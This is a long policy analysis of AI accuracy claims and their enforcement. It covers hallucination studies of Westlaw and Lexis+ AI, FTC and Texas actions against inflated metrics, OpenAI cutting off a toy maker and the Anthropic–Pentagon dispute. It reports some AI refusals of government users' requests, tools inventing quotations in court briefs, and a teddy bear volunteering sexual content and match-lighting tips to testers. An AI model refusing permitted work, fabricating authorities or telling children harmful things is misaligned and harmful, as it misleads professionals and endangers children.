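| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

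GPT-4 alone hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools did better, but none came close to its advertised accuracy. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about five percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between that rate and "nearly zero".

Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 came largely from leaving more questions without a full answer. About 44% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, and Magesh and colleagues judged them not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's lower overall hallucination rate is still a benefit, because a tool that declines to answer spares the lawyer an error. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly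 more reliable than GPT-4 when it answered.

Many of the errors would be hard to spot. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer can find out that a case is invented by searching for it, but has to read a real case to learn that the court decided the opposite of the tool's answer.

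Magesh and colleagues found that the causes of hallucination differed between products. Faulty reasoning appeared in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and the tool had often retrieved useful documents but misread them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, at 47%. A better database would therefore have done little to prevent most of Westlaw's errors, although the advertising presented the database as the safeguard.

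### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and checklists, rather than Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters reasonably objected that this was the wrong product for the questions, but it had refused three requests for access to the right one, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and they asked it the same questions. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

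Dahn replied on a Thomson Reuters blog that the company's own tests, with two lawyers grading each answer, showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. He suspected that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues had said that they chose difficult questions and were not estimating the everyday error rate. That rate may well be lower than 33%. But even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten was not accurate, which is far from "nearly zero", and Thomson Reuters did not publish the data behind the figure.

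The full interview shows that Dahn was talking mainly about made-up cases and statutes. LexisNexis relied on a similar distinction. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that "linked" meant the user could open the cited document, and that the company could not validate a citation without a link. On this reading, the advertisement promised only that the document existed. Magesh and colleagues responded that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would then count as hallucination-free.

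Pfeifer also said that LexisNexis had itself measured a much lower rate, but nobody outside the company could check this. He added that a new version released in late April had addressed many of the problems. That is plausible, but it left customers with a product that no outsider had tested. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that providing evidence about marketed products "should not be incumbent on academic researchers alone".

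LexisNexis disputed the study's definition but still used its results. On 1 June 2024 it announced, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, that its tool gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI. The LexisNexis tool's rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's main tool.

### Newer tests

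Both companies have since replaced the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. There is little independent evidence on the newer ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys the research and finds few studies, which are slow to appear and test different tasks.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers. Evaluators scored the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. Every AI product scored higher overall than the lawyers, who worked without generative AI.

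By July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers, a general product with web search was as accurate as the specialised ones. An integrator can lose its accuracy advantage when the developer improves its own product, and a claim such as "more accurate than ChatGPT" then becomes false even though the integrator's product has not changed.

Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in those results. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. Some of the tested companies are also Vals AI customers. The published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs, since companies with poor results can withdraw.

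In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did test the two large companies' tools, on a task the companies advertise heavily. Westlaw offers to search the statutes of all 50 states at once and deliver "comprehensive reports". The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. They checked the answers against a survey that government lawyers spend six months compiling.

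Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%, and a general model with ordinary retrieval had scored 66% in an earlier test. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the government's list. Westlaw found 91%, but half of the laws it reported were not on the list.

These figures may somewhat understate the tools' performance. The government's survey had omissions, and Afane and colleagues corrected for them only when scoring STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query also forced them to shorten the background to each question. But missing 71% of the listed laws is hard to reconcile with LexisNexis's advertising that the tool lowers the risk of missing something. STARA scored 83% before the corrections and 92% after, so a specialised product can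 beat a general model by a wide margin if carefully designed for the task.

*United States v. Farris* (2026) shows what can happen when a user trusts such a product. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the briefs. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The cited authorities were real, but three quotations did not appear in them, and the briefs misstated what two of the cases had decided.

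Howe had worked on the first draft for six hours without catching the errors, and he told the court that he was "not familiar" with the program. The judges held him responsible for the false quotations even though the cases were real, which is consistent with the broad definition of hallucination. They cited Magesh and colleagues for the point that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when a trusted company sells it. The court denied Howe his fee, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court imposed no penalty on Thomson Reuters, which was not a party. The lawyer's position here is much like the doctor's under the learned intermediary doctrine.

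The case shows that CoCounsel's problem with inventing quotations had not gone away, but one case cannot show how often it happens. Howe also used a newer version than the one Casetext had advertised as not making up facts.

### When an integrator may claim more than the developer

LexisNexis could have truthfully advertised that Lexis+ AI gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of a set of difficult questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. This would have been a strong claim, backed by an independent test, that the product was more reliable than the bare model. Nabla's retraining of Whisper may have justified a similar comparison, if Nabla had tested enough audio.

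An accuracy claim needs evidence from the finished product, because the integrator's additions can raise or lower accuracy. The test questions should resemble the buyers' work, and the seller has to say what it counted as an error, since one company may use "hallucination" only for invented cases while another includes misread ones. The evidence also has to concern the version on sale. LexisNexis released its new version within weeks of the test, so even a truthful figure would soon have described a product that customers could no longer buy.

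The test is hard to repeat because, once researchers publish their questions, a company can fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying weakness, as Magesh and colleagues warned. A company that wants a reliable figure for each version needs new questions for each one and someone with legal training to grade the answers. This is expensive, but much less so than the trials a drug maker runs to add a use to a drug's label.

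No finite number of correct answers can prove that a system is "hallucination-free." Software can check LexisNexis's narrower promise by confirming that every link leads to a real document. A seller can therefore guarantee that a citation exists, but can only estimate how often citations support the answers.

### Pieces and its "severe hallucination rate"

Sellers can also claim an error rate so low that it is nearly as hard to support as a claim of zero errors. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had recently announced it had produced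 more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays.

Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or less than 1 per 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The Attorney General investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate", and announced a settlement in September 2024.

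The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to follow certain rules without admitting that it broke the law. If Pieces advertises such metrics, it must either clearly explain what they mean and how it calculates them or have an outside auditor substantiate them, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. Pieces must also disclose known risks of error and must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, according to State AG Report. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement imposed none.

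Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also pointed out that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can cancel it on request after one year.

### Why the claim needs about 300,000 checked notes

The public dispute does not show who was right about the rate, but we can calculate how much evidence the claim needed. If severe errors occur independently in 1 note in 100,000, the chance that *n* notes contain none is 0.99999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 299,600. A company that checks roughly 300,000 notes and finds no severe errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. Finding no severe errors in a smaller sample would not be enough, because a product with a higher rate could too easily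 do the same.

At five minutes per note, comparing 300,000 notes with patients' records would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If the check found one severe error, the required number of notes would rise to about 474,000. If clinicians missed half of the severe errors, they would have to check 600,000 notes and find none.

The advertised rate also depends on whether "per 100,000" refers to summaries, sentences or single facts. If Pieces counted facts and a summary contained 50 of them, the same rate would mean one severe error per 2,000 summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would affect about 2,700 patients, instead of 54 if Pieces counted summaries. The evidence would be easier to collect, because 300,000 facts would fill only 6,000 summaries, but the product would be much less safe than most readers would assume. The duty to define the metric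 is therefore the most useful part of the Texas settlement.

Casting doubt on the claim takes far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 notes would have only a 3% chance of finding a severe error, so finding one would be a good reason to demand the company's data. The check would take about 250 hours of staff time, which a large hospital could spare.

### Substantiation

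US advertising law already requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC derives this requirement, called substantiation, from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice on Workado, the FTC alleged that the company's accuracy claim was untrue or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it when it advertised. The last possibility matters most for AI because the FTC can establish it without measuring the product, by asking what evidence the company had when it published the advertisement.

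DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot gave advice and wrote legal documents as well as a human lawyer, and that it had not employed lawyers to check the service's quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It may not claim that the service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

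The test results Workado had on file were the students' results for research abstracts. The FTC order, which the commissioners approved 3-0 in August 2025, requires the company to keep the evidence for any new claim, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years.

The requirement to substantiate claims therefore applies to an integrator that claims more than the developer does. If the integrator has not tested its own product, it has only the developer's evidence, which supports only the developer's claims. An integrator that has run proper tests can advertise the improvement they show. The rule applies whether or not the two companies have a contract, and whether or not the integrator has read the model card.

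It is less clear how good the tests must be. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about how the model was trained and tested. A company with 187 clean audio clips, as Nabla had, has some evidence, but without a settled standard it is hard to tell in advance whether a regulator would accept it. The FTC could help by stating the minimum evidence for common claims, such as how many cases must be checked to support an advertised error rate.

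### Enforcement in 2026

Much of the enforcement has moved to the states. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) reported in June that state attorneys general, rather than federal regulators, were leading it. They mostly use general consumer protection laws, as Texas did. Buchalter (2026) describes a Connecticut memorandum that lists existing state laws on unfair trade, privacy, competition and discrimination as applying to AI.

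One priority for state attorneys general is AI products marketed as substitutes for licensed professionals, according to a July analysis by lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, summarised in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Regulators generally do not object when a lawyer or doctor uses AI as an aid. Most legal research tools and medical scribes would therefore fall outside that priority, because their makers sell them to professionals and tell those professionals to check the output. The states can still act when such a company advertises a false figure, as the Pieces case shows.

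The FTC brought these cases long after the products went on sale. Its DoNotPay order covers subscribers from 2021, but the agency announced its complaint in September 2024. Workado was selling its detector with the 98.3% claim in October 2023, nearly two years before the final order. A ban on future advertisements does not help a student whom a lecturer wrongly accused in the meantime.

The remedies are also small. Pieces paid no penalty, and the FTC's summary of Workado's obligations includes no payment. A seller that expects, at worst, an order to stop making a claim has little financial reason to pay for 25,000 hours of checking first. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since hospitals and law firms read news about their suppliers.

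US courts and the FTC generally treat vague boasts that no buyer could measure as puffery, which needs no evidence. A company that replaces "under 1 in 100,000" with "answers you can trust" has removed the claim that anyone could test. If regulators were strict only about numerical claims, buyers could therefore end up with less information. The Texas terms partly avoid this problem because they require Pieces to disclose known risks of error as well as explain its figures.

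Companies can also rely on disclaimers. Since the launch of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, its home page has carried a notice that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should use it alongside other research. The notice identifies the kind of problem, but few readers would take "occasionally" to mean that a third of the answers to hard questions were wrong. Dahn conceded that such products "could be more explicit about specific limitations". The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so fine print does not make up for a false headline. A prominent notice inside the product still gives the company a defence and shifts the work of checking to the user. In 2026, one company facing a state action pointed to its disclaimers that its characters were fictional and no substitute for professional advice, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses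 on Notice*.

### Whether rivals could police the claims

Competitors have reasons to act sooner than a regulator, and they can sue under the Lanham Act, as Novo Nordisk did over compounded semaglutide. Novo struggled to prove the advertising false because nobody had tested those drugs. AI companies can get such proof more easily, because they can test a rival's software on the same few hundred questions within weeks. In June 2024, LexisNexis already had independent results that contradicted Thomson Reuters's claim of "nearly zero".

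LexisNexis advertised the comparison instead of suing Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters could also have used Magesh and colleagues' results to attack LexisNexis's "100% hallucination-free" claim, so a lawsuit by either company would have invited one in return. When every large seller in a market exaggerates, none of them may want a judge to examine the claims. A smaller company with good test results and modest advertising would have more to gain from suing, but less money for lawyers.

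Outside researchers also have trouble getting access to the tools. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in their questions by hand, and Thomson Reuters refused them its main tool until the first results embarrassed it. A seller could use the same terms to keep out a competitor. Employees can see internal tests that outsiders can't, but they could rarely get a whistleblower reward like the one in the Neurontin case for reporting a company that sells to private law firms.

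## A toy maker and the Pentagon: developers enforcing usage policies

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can act on an integrator more directly than regulators, rivals or whistleblowers can, because the integrator's product stops working without the model. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off a toy company whose teddy bear had talked to testers about sex and matches. Three months later, Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions for the US Department of Defense, a much larger customer, which then cut off Anthropic.

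### What the policies require

A usage policy binds integrators because they have to accept it to get access to the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers customers who reach its Claude models through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and the people who use the finished products. Anthropic runs systems that look for violations, and safeguards that can block some answers in real time. When it suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

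A developer can therefore act within days and on suspicion alone, whereas the FTC's final order against Workado came nearly two years after the advertisements. But a developer cannot fine anyone, and Anthropic says only that it "may" act. Its policy doesn't commit it to publishing its decisions or telling the integrator's customers about them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have special rules for medicine and law. Under Anthropic's rules, if Claude recommends a treatment or advises someone on a legal case, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the output before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output and any licence the law requires for the work, and remains responsible for the output's accuracy. The company using Claude must also tell the patient or client clearly that AI produced the recommendation. The same rules cover nine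 other areas, including hiring, lending, insurance and housing.

OpenAI's 2025 rule on tailored legal and medical advice works similarly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that the company revised its policies again on 21 October 2026. The revision also covered human review in high-stakes settings and protections for children and teenagers.

Anthropic's rules would do little to inform the people affected of a model's stated limitations. A company has to disclose that it used AI but doesn't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model, so a patient who learns that AI helped choose a treatment can't look up the model card. The policy also doesn't require an integrator to test its product or pass on what Anthropic has published about Claude's limitations.

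The review requirement also has a large exception for internal drafting, research or summarising, as long as the output is not the final recommendation. Most legal research tools and medical scribes would probably qualify, because a lawyer or doctor decides what to do with the draft. Anthropic leaves the checking to that professional, as the learned intermediary doctrine does, but the professional's check can fail, as it did with Steven Howe's briefs.

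Anthropic requires companies that build its models into children's products to follow a separate set of guidelines and the law. It also requires any chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI forbids any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old", a rule it has enforced against at least one toy maker.

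### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma for $99. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. In autumn 2025, researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, tested Kumma and three other AI toys: Curio's Grok, Miko 3 and Little Learners' Robot MINI.

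Kumma told the researchers how to find and light matches, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). When they mentioned "kink", the bear discussed it in detail and asked about the user's sexual preferences, the news agency AFP reported. In other conversations, lasting up to an hour, it explained sex positions.

A toy that can be led into saying such things at all breaks OpenAI's rule, though the tests can't show how often Kumma said them to children. FoloToy could fairly object that the conversations were unnatural. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reported that the researchers agreed children would be unlikely to mention "kink" to a teddy bear or ask an adult's follow-up questions. But they were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit ideas of its own. The objection is much weaker for the matches, since a small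 child may well ask a toy about fire.

OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy, and PIRG announced this on 14 November. FoloToy said it would take Kumma off the market for a safety audit. OpenAI also told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that its rules cover every developer using its models and that "we monitor and enforce them".

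OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly, but only after PIRG had reported the problem. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, so the bear's conversations passed through machines that OpenAI controls. One possible reason OpenAI missed the problem is that adults can legally talk about sex, and the words alone may not show that the user is talking to a teddy bear. FoloToy's instructions to the model probably did show this, but someone at OpenAI, or some software, would have had to compare them with the conversations.

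PIRG used a simpler method. It got the toys and talked to them. OpenAI could have bought the same bear for $99. A developer that did this for a sample of products, starting with those for children and patients, would learn things it cannot learn from traffic, such as what the manufacturer promises on the box and website. One advocate complained to The New York Times that families "have not been getting honest information" from the marketing of AI toys. Advertisements never pass through the developer's servers, so monitoring alone will rarely catch an integrator whose advertising contradicts a stated limitation.

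OpenAI had enforced its policy as far as it could, but the bear later went back on sale without OpenAI. According to AFP, FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Only new tests like PIRG's could show whether the bear behaves better on Coze. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told CNN that taking one product off the market was "a good step but far from a systemic fix".

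### Routers and gateways

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any company that gives others direct access to its models to get its review and approval. The rule explicitly covers model routers and AI gateways, which forward requests from many customers to one or more developers' models. Approved companies must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any concerns and enforce the rules consistently across their services.

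If a router forwards the requests of a thousand customers through one account, OpenAI may notice a forbidden request without knowing who sent it. Suspending the router would also cut off the other 999 customers. The new rule requires the router to find the offender itself. Anthropic's policy already bans reselling or forwarding access to Claude through unauthorised means.

OpenAI does not require a company to get approval just for building a model into its own app, though its other rules still apply. FoloToy would therefore not have needed approval for Kumma. The exception is understandable, because reviewing every app would take a lot of staff time and delay small companies with harmless products. A narrower requirement could cover products for children and products that give medical advice. Companies making these products would have to describe them and give the model's developer a working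 copy before launch.

### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, were in dispute because the department wanted Anthropic's limits on Claude removed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

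Anthropic had already given the department looser rules than other customers. Department staff could, for example, use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

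Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Language models make mistaken judgments, which are more dangerous when the models act with little human supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

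Anthropic's argument about surveillance was only partly about errors. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would be true even of a model that made no mistakes. Better test results could in principle resolve the dispute over the first ban, but not this one. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was never its only reason for them.

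The department mainly argued that elected leaders and their officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department also had a practical complaint. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. A commander would have good reason to reject an arrangement that depended on reaching the company in time.

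The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, makes a more general version of the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable". The two sides seem to have disagreed less about what Claude could do than about who should decide how to use it. The department wanted roughly the freedom doctors have to prescribe drugs off-label, which drug makers cannot forbid. It has a fair case, because it tests each model before using it and knows more about warfare than Anthropic does. But an autonomous weapon could repeat a mistake many times before anyone noticed, whereas a doctor who misjudges a drug harms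 one patient at a time.

### The government's response

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

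The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the department had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

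In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the California case did not support this. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and it cannot see the department's prompts. The department's version of Claude does record risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot access the scores. The ban on autonomous weapons was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could neither enforce technically nor check.

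Anthropic could see even less of how the department used Claude than OpenAI could see of how the teddy bear used its model. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets without supervision, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a news report or a contractor. The department was fighting over a clause it could have broken without the company noticing. It may have done so because it took the contract seriously, or because it objected to the principle more than to any practical effect.

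### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also made clear that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

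After the ruling, a Pentagon official confirmed that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the second law was still in place, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing Claude as a security risk. He relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

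The California order describes the same events less dramatically. The refusals it discusses happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software supplier, questioned the use of the technology. Amodei then told the department, before it imposed the ban, that the company had no objection.

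The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its use. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term fits the second description more easily than the first. The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and Katsas that it had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

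Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government's appeal in California was still open in October.

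Next year's defence spending bill, if Congress passes it, would bar the department from designating a US company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing in California.

### Who can afford to enforce

A developer earns money from every request its integrators send, so it loses revenue when it suspends an integrator. FoloToy was probably a small account, and keeping it would have hurt OpenAI's reputation much more than dropping it. A developer would be more tempted to overlook a large integrator's violations if reporters were unlikely to notice them, as with a medical service whose "qualified reviewer" approves hundreds of recommendations an hour. The makers of the fentanyl products also had a financial reason to overlook violations.

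Suspension may also be too harsh a penalty to use often. If a developer cut off a hospital software supplier, doctors who had done nothing wrong could lose the software. Anthropic's intermediate steps, such as warnings and limits on access, are more useful in such cases. A developer could also publish how many customers it warns or suspends each year, and for what kinds of violation, so outsiders could judge whether it enforces its rules against large accounts.

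Anthropic's behaviour toward the Pentagon is evidence that developers do not always put revenue first. The company stood to lose the $200 million agreement and told the Washington court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But giving way would also have damaged its reputation, which rests partly on caution. Most developers will probably have less to gain from refusing.

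Even Anthropic gave a powerful customer much better terms than a toy company would get. Its policy now allows it to tailor the restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. There is good reason for this, since an intelligence agency has lawful tasks that nobody else has, but it also means that a customer's bargaining power partly decides which limits apply to it.

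The department's strongest bargaining tool was that it could turn to other developers, and like FoloToy, it changed supplier when one refused. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and that OpenAI made its own deal with the department after the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The Pentagon had meanwhile planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

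The Washington court counted both the contract terms and the refusals trained into Claude as support for excluding the company. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon would have reason to keep its limits out of contracts and model training and to state them only in the model card, which the department could ignore.

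## European and US rules on passing limitations down the chain

A developer can choose not to enforce its usage policy, for example to keep a large customer, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places legal duties on the developer, the integrator and the deployer. Several of these duties concern stated limitations. Most of them cover "high-risk" systems, which are mainly AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and credit, and AI that serves a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices.

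A hypothetical company in Lyon sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software runs on a large developer's general-purpose model, and a hotel chain buys it to fill vacancies. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. It calls the company legally responsible for a system its "provider". Here that is the Lyon company, the integrator, because it built the system and sells it under its own name.

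### What the developer must tell the integrator

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that intend to build on it. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties.

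The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy and licence, the size and format of inputs, and information about the training and testing data. It has no entry for known limitations or test results. The developer must record its test results, but only has to give them to regulators that ask. A developer could fill in every entry without telling the Lyon company how often the model invents qualifications for candidates. That would probably breach the general duty, but a regulator would have to argue about what counts as a good understanding.

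Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission (2025) published the code's transparency chapter in July 2025. Signatories record the details in one standard form, which the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had introduced. They also commit to answering integrators' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. This commitment may help the Lyon company more than the form does, because the company can ask how the model handles applications in Finnish or gaps in a career, provided it knows to ask about them.

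Developers of open models are exempt from this duty if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and information on its design and use under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The exemption makes sense if open developers publish their models' limitations anyway, but few model cards on Hugging Face include them. Cards for the general-purpose models that the exemption covers may be better.

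### When someone else becomes responsible

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* describes three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that merely fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the model itself only in exceptional cases.

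Suppose the hotel chain skips the Lyon company and uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank its applicants. European law allows this, but because the chain has changed the chatbot's purpose, it takes on the maker's duties, including the testing and documentation that the maker did not do for this use. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has no comparable duties.

The chatbot's original maker then has to help. The original Act already required it to cooperate and supply the necessary information. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that, where relevant, the maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, give access for testing, and inform the new provider of "known limitations and failure modes". A failure mode is a way a system tends to go wrong, such as favouring applicants who copy phrases from the job advertisement.

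The maker owes none of this if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. It is fair not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but a user who ignores the ban probably needs the list of failure modes most. A maker can also avoid the duty by banning high-risk uses in its terms. Anthropic would struggle to rely on this exception for hiring, because its usage policy allows Claude to help with hiring if a qualified person reviews the output.

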